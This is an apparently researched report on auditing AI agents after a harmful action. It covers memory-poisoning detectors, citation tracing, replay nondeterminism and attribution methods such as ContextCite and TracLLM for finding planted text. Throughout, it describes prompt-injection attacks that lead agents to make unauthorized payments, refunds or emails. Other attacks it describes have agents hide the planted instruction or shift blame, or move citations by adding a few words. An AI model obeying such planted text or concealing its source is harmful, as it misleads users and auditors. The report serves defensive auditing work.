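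Even when retrieval is silent, the log will contain evidence of how the memory got there if the agent saved the planted text with a logged tool call. Leong's first logs recorded that the agent had saved something but not what it had saved, so Leong repeated the experiment with the call's arguments included. In all 37 successful attacks flagged for a save, the agent had stored the attacker's text. Without the arguments, a save is weak evidence, because saves also came before the message in two-thirds of harmless sessions.

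### Why the same trace fails as a detector

Leong's detector is a simple rule that flags any session with a lookup before a send. In its original test, it caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of 601 unsuccessful ones. But every session in the test contained planted text, and most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because a defense had blocked the lookup or the agent had refused to follow the planted rule, so the test is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy in ordinary use.

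Leong then collected 4,160 harmless sessions from 13 models, in which the agent could use stored facts such as meeting times and project deadlines to write to its team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent looked up a fact before sending a message, and no others. It flagged 24.7% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged 76% to 100% of sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which usually checked memory before writing, and none from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which wrote without checking.

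Even these differences between models varied with the memory tool. GPT-4.1 never checked memory first when it had to request a fact by its exact name, but did so in 33 of 40 harmless sessions when it could search memory. Changing the memory tool can therefore change the false-positive rate even if the model and the number of attacks stay the same.

Checking the recipient did not solve the problem, because Leong gave agents legitimate reasons to email clients, vendors and auditors outside the organization. A rule that flags external recipients flagged all 129 emails the agents sent, and a rule that also requires a lookup flagged 58 (45%). The pattern also appeared when attacks failed. In 20 attacks each on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, the agent always retrieved the false rule before writing an email but never sent anything to the attacker.

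An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check of recipients. The current version, which includes corrections from September 2026, withdraws that recommendation and the claim that the pattern is a deployable detector. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of the pattern's flags would be correct, even at the lower false-positive rate.

The pattern can still help an auditor who already knows that an agent sent data to the wrong address. If the agent could have learned the address only from a logged lookup, the auditor can check the results of the lookups made before the message was sent and ignore later ones. A simple mistake, such as a mismatched tool name, can spoil even this search. Leong's detector caught none of 38 attacks when the memory tool's name differed from the one in the detector's training data, and 33 of the 38 after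 Leong matched the names.

An operator can remove the blind spot by logging the software's own retrievals. OpenTelemetry already provides entries for them, so the model doesn't need a new tool. The entries would show which memories the software inserted, and the auditor could then check whether a planted rule was in the context. Harmless memories would appear in the same entries, so the false-positive problem would remain.

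### Linking a citation to a document

Some assistants list the sources they relied on. To use such a list, an auditor first has to work out which documents the assistant was referring to. Yun and colleagues tested this using saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank in which an agent reads bills and messages, makes payments and updates account details.

Before each tool call, the agent was supposed to write a short explanation and list the inputs behind the action, using identifiers such as "in-3". In one case, an agent read a bill and paid the account listed on it, citing in-3. The log shows that the account number appears in the bill. But without a table matching identifiers to inputs, an auditor can only make a reasonable guess that in-3 was the bill.

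Yun and colleagues prepared 64 cases of this kind and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, investigate them. The models had to say which earlier records contained a given value and which of those the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the second question was impossible to answer without the table, so the right response was that the evidence was insufficient.

When the table was missing, Sonnet found every record that contained the value. But it also named a cited source in 26 of the 28 cases where it should have declined, and 22 of these unsupported claims happened to be correct. Luna made 21 unsupported claims, 12 of them correct. A test that scored only accuracy would have counted the correct guesses as successes. Comparing the two models' answers would not have reliably exposed them either, since both models made the same correct but unsupported claim in 11 cases.

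Adding the table reduced the unsupported claims in these 28 cases to 4 for Sonnet and 5 for Luna. Sonnet then gave a correct, supported answer in 24 cases, and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched the text and looked up the identifiers made no mistakes in all 64 cases, with or without the table, so it is the better tool for this part of an audit. A language model may still help with questions that exact matching can't settle, such as whether an agent paraphrased a document.

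The researchers removed the table deliberately, so their results don't show how often real logs lack one. The cases also came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Still, Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness on coding tasks. They asked three models to describe what an agent had done and to quote the evidence. The models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they cited did not appear in the material.

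A correctly identified citation still shows only what the agent reported using. Yun and colleagues tried to test whether a suspected source had caused an unauthorized action by removing the source and running the agent again. Only one case qualified for this test. They ran it twice with the source and twice without, and the agent did not repeat the action in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the source had caused it. As this case shows, the original behavior may not recur in a replay even when nothing has changed.

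The saved runs also show why an auditor should not assume that a bad action had a planted cause. Of 694 completed runs, 23 contained an action that broke the study's authorization rules. In at least 5 of those 23, no planted text had reached the agent. Only 3 of the 23 had a recorded link between the action and an earlier input that the researchers could investigate.

### The model's citations as evidence

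Even when the log identifies each cited document, a cited document may have had no effect on the answer, as with supplier B's price list. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model can produce a statement from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to support it.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a citation can move to another document. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five retrieved passages, and asked it to cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one example, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays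 the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a fourth set based on web pages. The original passage remained in the context throughout. The model had cited none of the altered passages for these claims before the change, so the four added words account for the movement.

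Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test measures only how often a citation moves after someone adds matching words. Some citations that didn't move may still not reflect what the model used, and those that moved might have been faithful before the change. The test does show that a few added words can change which document a model cites without changing its answer. A marketing agency could use this to get a page cited even if it contributed nothing to the answer.

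Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Their citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also used one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

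For an audit, the more dangerous error is failing to cite a planted document that changed the output. In a separate set of 54 runs with planted text, Yun and colleagues found four that led to an unauthorized action. In all four, the agent did not list the input containing the planted text as a source for that action, although in two it had cited the input earlier. The four runs came from the same model and the same bill-paying task, so they don't show how often this happens.

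### The model's stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and agents often explain an action before taking it. An auditor can use this text to find items worth testing. If the assistant wrote that it chose supplier B because of the reviews, the auditor has good reason to start with the reviews. But the explanation is also model output, and it may not describe how the model actually reached its answer.

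The log may not contain the model's full reasoning, because some providers hide it or return only a summary, and operators can turn it off. Any reasoning that was saved may not match the rest of the record. VERITAS, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues cited by Khan and Bhuyan, found that the written reasoning of two of the search agents described above did not always agree with their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. An auditor can look for mismatches by comparing the reasoning with the tool calls. A mismatch is a reason to distrust the explanation, but agreement doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one.

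In the study by Yun and colleagues, the agent's explanation did not make it easier to find the source of a value. With the tool log alone, Luna correctly identified every earlier record containing the value in 60 of 64 cases. When the researchers added the agent's explanation and its list of sources, Luna's score fell to 55 and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that explanations do harm, but there was no sign of a benefit. However, the study tested finding matching text, and an explanation might be more useful when a document influenced a decision without supplying an exact value.

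Planted text can also shape the explanation. A review written to favor supplier B could tell the assistant to recommend B and to justify the choice by B's prices. The assistant might then write several sentences about the price list without mentioning the review, and an auditor who followed its reasoning and citations would check the wrong document. Yun and colleagues designed one attack that told the agent to conceal the planted instruction and another meant to shift the blame to a harmless input. The second attack did not reach the agent in any of its 214 completed runs, so they could not test whether it would work. An auditor who suspects planted text should test the items that the explanation leaves out as well as those it mentions.

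## How faithfully a recorded decision can be re-run

To find out whether the reviews changed the recommendation, the auditor has to rerun the assistant from its saved context, first unchanged and then without the reviews. The unchanged runs show how much the output varies by itself. If the assistant recommends supplier C in one unchanged run out of ten, a single run without the reviews that also ends in C proves little. If the original recommendation never recurs, as in the removal test by Yun and colleagues, the auditor has no effect to measure.

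### Why the same context can give a different output

Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. The software around a language model draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. If "supplier B" has a probability of 0.90, about one run in ten will name another supplier. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

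Re-running a model on the same input at temperature zero often doesn't reproduce the original output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

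Re-running a decision can give a different answer because of rounding. Computers store each number to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order varies because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines divide long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The purchasing manager's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because graphics chips (GPUs) work on many parts of a sum at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Its evidence is that a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

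These rounding differences rarely change a token, but one changed token alters the context for every token after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and very few matched after it. A tool call near the start of an output should therefore be easier to reproduce than a recommendation at the end of a long explanation.

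A later replay may also run on a different system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) points out that a vendor who runs a model on its own servers can change the model or withdraw the service. The auditor can then test only another version, which may give the reviews more or less weight. A fault in the serving software may also be repaired before the replay. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who replayed one of those answers after the repair would not see the fault that caused it.

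Unsaved reasoning creates a different difficulty, because the recorded answer depended on it. If c is the context, r the reasoning and y the answer, then

p(y | c) = Σ over r of p(r | c) × p(y | c, r)

Without the text of r, the auditor can't compute p(y | c, r) for the recorded run. Scoring the answer directly after the context would treat the model as if it had answered without reasoning. The auditor can instead let the model reason again many times and count how often it reaches the same answer. This estimates the whole sum, but not the answer's probability given the reasoning the model actually wrote.

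Tools can also make a replay differ from the recorded run. A search repeated a month later may return different reviews, and repeating an order would buy the goods twice. The auditor can avoid both problems by giving the model the saved results instead of calling the tools, as long as the replay follows the recorded path. But if removing the reviews leads the assistant to search for complaints about supplier B, the record contains no result for that search. The auditor then has to run it live or make up a plausible result, and either choice could affect the recommendation.

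### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests share the batch. The lab changed the three kinds of operation that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication, and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In attention, ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep four processor cores busy, but use a different number of groups when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so the same tokens form three full groups and a last group of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

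Making a model's output repeatable slows generation. Generating 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the lab's first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that repeatable mode slows SGLang, a program for running models, by an average of 34%. SGLang also makes sampling repeatable by deriving the random numbers from a seed that the user sends with each request, so the same context and seed give the same output even above temperature zero. LMSYS recommends the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

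Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large sets of requests. They also found that when one of 11 requests running together needed a repeatable output, speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because all 11 had to use the slower routines.

An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast software and checks them afterward. After each block of, say, 32 tokens, it runs the model over the block again in a pass of fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, discards the rest and resumes from there. It also replaces the fast run's intermediate results with those from the checking pass, since rounding differences could affect later tokens.

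In the 11-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be repeatable, it regenerated between 0% and 11% of the tokens, depending on the workload. Gond and colleagues measured speed on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and in their prototype each check briefly pauses every request on the server.

An auditor with a copy of the model can take the simpler option of running it locally, one request at a time, with a fixed seed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that a model run this way replays exactly because the batch never changes.

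For an audit, though, all these methods must already have been in use when the assistant made the recommendation. If the original run took place on an ordinary busy server, later repeatable runs will agree with one another but may not match the record.

Repeatability can also make a fragile result look robust. Suppose the model gives suppliers B and C almost equal probability. Deleting an irrelevant sentence might switch the answer, and at temperature zero a repeatable system would switch it every time. The auditor could mistake this consistency for strong influence unless they also checked the probabilities.

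### Checking a record without reproducing it exactly

DiFR is a method for cases where exact reproduction isn't possible, for instance because the verifier has a different type of GPU. The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the saved context followed by the recorded output. In a single pass, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token at every position. Many programs choose a token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total:

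zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which depends only on the random seed. A verifier who knows the seed can recreate the noise and work out which token the original software should have chosen. If the record contains that token, the discrepancy is zero. Otherwise, it is the difference between the expected token's total and the recorded token's total. Rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal totals, but the resulting discrepancy is small. A wrong model or setting produces more discrepancies, and larger ones.

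With the right model and settings, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. To detect a wrong configuration, the verifier averages the discrepancies over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be correct. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler change, lower precision in some stored intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled correct runs from different GPUs, their standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models.

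A single recommendation may contain only a hundred tokens, so DiFR is more useful for checking a batch of records from the same system. If the batch passes, the auditor has good reason to use the trusted copy for replays. The method might also detect a record with a missing message, since the output would fit the saved context badly. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested only changes to the model and its settings.

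The verifier also needs the model's weights and exact sampling procedure, so an outside auditor can use DiFR only on models with public weights. A company with a private model could still check its own records. At temperature zero there is no noise to recreate, so the verifier doesn't need a seed.

### Scoring the recorded answer or generating a new one

The same kind of single pass lets an auditor score the recorded answer with the reviews removed. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

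Alternatively, the auditor can have the model write new answers from the altered context and count how many recommend B. The two approaches measure different things and need different access to the model.

| | Scoring the recorded output | Generating new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The probability of the exact recorded words | How often the model makes the same decision, in any words |
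| What the provider must offer | The probability of each token in a text the auditor supplies | The ability to run the model again, preferably with control of temperature and seed |
| Runs per context | One, plus a few to measure rounding noise | Dozens or more |
| If the reasoning is missing | An exact score is impossible | The model reasons again |
| Later tool calls | Stay as recorded | May change, so the auditor needs working or simulated tools |

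Both approaches need the model version that made the recorded decision. If the provider returns only generated text, the auditor can't score the recorded answer and has to generate new ones. Shah adds that some current models may not accept a temperature setting, so the auditor may be unable to reduce randomness and would then need more replays.

Scores vary a little too, because rounding affects the probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions 50 times on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with other questions in the same batch. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

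The large variations occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two competing tokens, a small change Δ in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of one of them by about

p(1 − p) × Δ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The same rounding error therefore has about 25 times as much effect on an evenly balanced choice as on a nearly certain one.

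This matters for small influence scores. Removing one review of supplier B lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, and a difference of 0.02 could be rounding noise. The auditor should score each context several times and distrust any difference no larger than the variation between identical runs. The two reviews' joint effect of 0.70 is far too large for rounding to explain. But Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU, and they caution that models spread over several GPUs may behave differently.

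### How many replays are enough

Generating new outputs adds much more noise than rounding does. Suppose the assistant placed an order with supplier B, and the auditor replays the decision 20 times unchanged and 20 times with one item removed. The order recurs in 18 of the unchanged replays (90%) and 13 of the others (65%). That difference of 25 percentage points looks like substantial influence.

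To see how much of this could be chance, the auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval for each rate. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives 0.70 to 0.97 for the unchanged replays and 0.43 to 0.82 for the others. Combining the two gives the limits for the difference:

lower limit = 0.25 − √[(0.90 − 0.70)² + (0.82 − 0.65)²] ≈ −0.01

upper limit = 0.25 + √[(0.97 − 0.90)² + (0.65 − 0.43)²] ≈ 0.48

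The interval includes zero, so 20 runs of each kind do not show whether the item had any effect. The effect could also be nearly twice as large as observed. A simpler textbook formula gives an interval from 0.003 to 0.497, which just excludes zero, so the auditor should choose a method before seeing the results.

If the same rates held over 100 runs of each kind, the interval would shrink to between 0.14 and 0.36. An auditor who expects rates of 90% and 65% needs a little over 40 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 90% and 80%, the number rises to about 200. Testing five documents separately takes five altered sets of runs plus the unchanged set, and increases the chance that at least one document with no influence will look influential by luck.

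### Replaying an agent step by step

When an agent works in several steps, the auditor may also want to know which step led to the harm. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the harm, but it only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

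Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source program, looks for such a step by experiment. It treats the run as a causal model, in which each event depends on earlier ones and an investigator can replace one event and let the rest follow. Shah writes the run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where s₀ is the starting state, aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool result that comes back, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1. The investigator defines the score. In the refund case, y could be 1 if a refund went out and 0 if not. The program offers five interventions:

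- `do_resample` draws the action at step k again from the same model and the same context.
- `do_action` forces a particular action.
- `do_observation` replaces a tool result.
- `do_context` edits the message history.
- `do_policy` switches to another model from step k onward.

An auditor could test the effect of the supplier reviews by using `do_observation` to return search results without them, or the effect of a suspicious memory by using `do_context` to delete it. After such a change, the agent continues from that point and makes its later decisions afresh. Repeating this many times gives the probability of a bad outcome under the change.

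Shah uses `do_resample` to find the decisive step. The program keeps everything before step k as recorded, resamples that step, lets the agent finish, and repeats this. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded one. However, resampling an early step also means resampling every later one.

Suppose the agent would decide to refund in half of all runs and would always carry out its decision. Redrawing the decision prevents the refund half the time. Redrawing the order lookup does too, because the agent then has to decide again. Redrawing the refund call or the confirmation never prevents it. The effect is therefore 0.5 for both the lookup and the decision and 0 for the other two steps, so effect size alone doesn't distinguish the lookup from the decision. Shah's rule is to choose the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that is the decision,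 the last step where a different choice could have prevented the refund.

The rule doesn't account for the size of the effect, so the step it selects can depend on the number of runs. If redrawing the refund call prevented the refund 3% of the time, the rule would probably select the decision after 20 runs but could select the call after 500. The rule also selects a step, not a context item, so the auditor still has to alter the context at that step to find out what influenced the decision.

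Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. For these, Shah applies the Shapley value to steps instead of documents. v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S stay as recorded and the agent redoes the others. The program estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of step orders. It runs new replays each time it estimates v(S), because reusing an earlier estimate would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

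Shah tested the methods on small simulated processes with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the resampling method identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step had no effect. The true total effect was 0.91, so each of the two steps should have received 0.455. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The resampling method gave the steps values that added up to more than the total effect, as leave-one-out did for the two certificate pages.

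The simulations show that the calculations work when the causes are simple, but they don't show how accurate the calculations are for a real agent. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools, which are stand-ins with reproducible results. Real tools with side effects are outside the program's scope. Using a language model to score outcomes can introduce further errors, so Shah prefers fixed rules, such as checking whether a refund went out.

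### Choosing which replays to run

The number of replays grows quickly. A log with 50 events, two possible changes to each event and 40 repeats of each change would take 4,000 replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, tried to predict from the log alone which events are worth replaying.

Cha and colleagues' program turns a log into a graph of messages, tool calls and memory entries. It then calculates 13 features of each event, such as how central it is in the graph and whether its information persisted in memory. They trained decision trees on the results of replays that removed one event at a time. The trees rank the events in a new log without running a language model.

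The team tested this on about 164,000 events from 37 groups of logs. In groups not used to train the trees, the five top-ranked events captured 93% of the events with the most effect in replays. A simpler formula using the same features captured 73%. In a separate comparison, random selection captured 45%, and a method that ran about 12 replays per log captured 91%.

These results may not carry over to planted text. In the test logs, 42% of events counted as having a large effect, but in an audit only one document may matter. Most of the logs were adapted from standard question sets, summarization tasks and coding problems, and the replays had no randomness. The labels came only from removing events, so the ranking could change if an auditor replaced a document instead.

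Cha and colleagues also adapted the method to 184 failed agent runs in which people had marked the decisive step. It ranked the right step first in 37% of runs in the group that averaged 9 steps, and in 24% in the group that averaged 52. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge on the same kinds of logs, scored 39% and 19%. An auditor could use such a ranking to decide what to replay first, but should not rule out a document because it ranked low.

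## Measuring influence by changing the context

Auditors who can re-run the model must decide how to alter the saved context. Removing one document at a time would miss the influence of the two near-identical reviews of supplier B, and testing every combination is impossible for a long context. Researchers have developed several methods between these extremes. All are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and either its outputs or the probabilities it assigns to a given output.

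### ContextCite: random removals and a linear model

Much of this work started with ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues released in 2024. It removes many items at once, at random, and works out each item's contribution from the pattern of results:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a shortened context by keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. Compute p, the probability of the original response given the shortened context.
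4. Repeat with new random selections.
5. Fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model is

log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where xᵢ is 1 if source i was in the shortened context and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the influence score of source i. The left side is the log-odds of the response. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which a sum of weights might not, but log-odds can take any value.

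In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. ContextCite scored every sentence using 32 shortened contexts, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 evaluations. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, so it works when only a few sources matter. To check whether this is common, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it at least halved or doubled the probability of a statement in the response. Even long contexts often had only a handful of relevant sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only logarithmically with the total number.

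Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer. The measured probabilities fell into four clusters, depending on whether the shortened context contained both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, as a linear model assumes.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues put the computation at 32 times that needed to generate the original response, although the runs can take place at the same time. An auditor can use the same set of runs to find out what influenced any part of the response, such as the choice of supplier B or a sentence about delivery times.

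### How well the linear model fits

The researchers measured the quality of the scores in two main ways. First, they removed the highest-scoring sources (the top one, three or five) and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. Second, they calculated the linear datamodeling score. To do this, they made new random removals, added up the scores of the sources that remained in each shortened context, and checked whether these totals ranked the contexts in the same order as the actual probabilities. They also measured the linear model's average error on removals that were not used to fit it.

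These tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about whole Wikipedia articles, questions that need evidence from several documents, and news articles to summarize. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that look inside the model. More runs improved the scores further. The fit was worse for individual words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend more heavily on one another.

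A linear model fails when sources repeat each other, because the response then changes only if every copy is gone. It also fails when sources work only together. The supplier example shows both problems. Fitting the model to all four combinations of two items, without the LASSO penalty, gives these predictions:

| Items in the context | Reviews: actual | Reviews: predicted | Certificate pages: actual | Certificate pages: predicted |
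|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Every item gets a weight of 1.79, so an auditor can't tell from the weights whether two items are copies of one review or certificate pages that are both needed. The prediction errors are different in the two cases, because the fitted model underestimates the effect of one review alone and overestimates the effect of one certificate page alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few removals out of the fitting and checking the predictions against them before trusting the scores. An auditor who finds large errors should test combinations of the top-scoring items directly.

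Extra copies also make the random removals less informative. Suppose B's agency had planted five copies of a review. A random selection leaves out all five only once in 32 times, so there is a 36% chance that all 32 shortened contexts still contain at least one copy. The scores would then contain almost no evidence that the reviews mattered.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. In an example from the paper, one sentence says that John lives in Boston, the next that Charlie lives in New York, and the third that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. An auditor can reduce this problem by removing whole documents instead of single sentences.

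Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether a planted instruction would get the highest score after a successful attack. On Phi-3-mini, a small model, the instruction scored highest in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks written by an optimization program. On Llama 3 8B, it scored highest in 90 of 91 optimized attacks. The paper's main text gives a figure of more than 95%, but only the Llama attacks reached it.

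One of ContextCite's failures may not have been an error. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained text planted to cause a refusal. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence about the protester probably was the cause. An auditor who knew only that the article contained planted text might have wrongly blamed that text for the refusal.

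### TracLLM: searching a long context in groups

TracLLM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is meant for contexts of ten thousand words or more. It starts from an output already known to be wrong, for example because a user reported it or a fact-checking system flagged it. The auditor chooses a number K, and the program returns the K texts that contributed most to the output.

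If the context has 200 passages and K is five, TracLLM first divides the passages into eight groups of 25 and scores each group as if it were a single item. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, cuts each in half, and scores the ten halves. It continues until the five remaining groups contain one passage each. This takes six rounds, with at most ten groups in any round.

The program scores each group in three ways. It calculates the leave-one-out score, estimates the Shapley value from 20 random orders, and calculates the single-text contribution, which is the probability of the output when the context contains only that group.

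Wang and colleagues changed the Shapley calculation to average only the largest 20% of an item's contributions. They argue that the smaller contributions are mostly noise, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes little in any order where it comes before the other facts. In the supplier example, this change raises each review's score from 0.35 to 0.68 and each certificate page's score from 0.35 to 0.70. The scores no longer add up to the whole effect, but an item keeps a high score if it makes a large difference in even a fifth of the orders.

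TracLLM runs the search once with each of three scoring methods, doubles the leave-one-out scores, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores. Combining the methods helps because they fail in different cases. Leave-one-out detects texts that affect the output only in combination, which single-text contribution misses, but it fails to detect copies, which single-text contribution catches.

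For the 200 passages, the three searches take roughly 1,300 evaluations, while calculating Shapley values directly from 20 orders takes 4,000. The proportional saving in time is larger because many of the evaluations use only part of the context. On stories averaging 18,409 words, TracLLM took about 11 minutes per output on a server with four GPUs, while the direct calculation took more than an hour and had similar accuracy.

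Wang and colleagues also prove that the search can't miss the responsible texts if three conditions hold. There must be no more than K responsible texts, and the program must use exact Shapley values, although in practice it estimates them from a sample. The output must also appear either only when all of the responsible texts are in the context, or whenever at least one of them is. The proof therefore doesn't cover a mixed case, such as two planted pages that work together and a third that works alone.

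### How accurately TracLLM found planted text

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and two kinds of attack. In the first, the team took a long document and inserted the same instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the question at five random places. They used 100 documents from each of three collections and divided them into 100-word passages. In the second attack, they added five false passages per question to a knowledge base and retrieved 50 texts for the model to read.

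Precision is the share of returned texts that were planted, and recall is the share of planted texts that the method returned. The table gives the results for one collection of each kind, MuSiQue for the long documents and Natural Questions for the false passages. In the second test, precision and recall were equal.

| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Seconds | False passages: precision and recall | Seconds |
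|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did poorly, as one would expect, because the context held five copies of an instruction and removing one leaves four others that can each produce the wrong answer. ContextCite had the same difficulty even with 500 runs, since on average only about 16 of them would have left out all five copies.

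Scoring each text alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about one-hundredth of the time. It did worse with fewer planted texts. When there was only one planted instruction, it found it in 84% of cases, while TracLLM found it in 93%. For a single false passage, the figures were 78% and 92%.

The gap was much larger when two planted texts had to work together. In this test, one text gave Bob's favorite phrase as "No idea" and the other told the model to answer with Bob's favorite phrase. Single-text contribution found 14% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 95%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and the team used a standard score called BLEU to measure how closely the wording of each new answer matched the original, rather than using output probabilities. Auditors who can only send text to a model and read its replies can therefore use the method.

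TracLLM always returns K passages, however many of them matter. With one planted instruction and K set to five, precision was only 0.24, so most of the returned passages were harmless. It would also return five passages for an answer that nobody had tampered with, so an auditor can't treat a passage as suspicious just because TracLLM returned it.

An auditor can check whether the returned passages include the cause by removing them and running the model again. With three planted instructions per document, the attack succeeded in 77% to 96% of cases before removal and in at most 3% afterward. In the knowledge-base test, the rate of wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% rate without an attack. If the wrong answer persists, the auditor can remove the five passages and repeat the search. With ten planted instructions, this took an average of 2.11 searches and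 found 80% of the planted passages.

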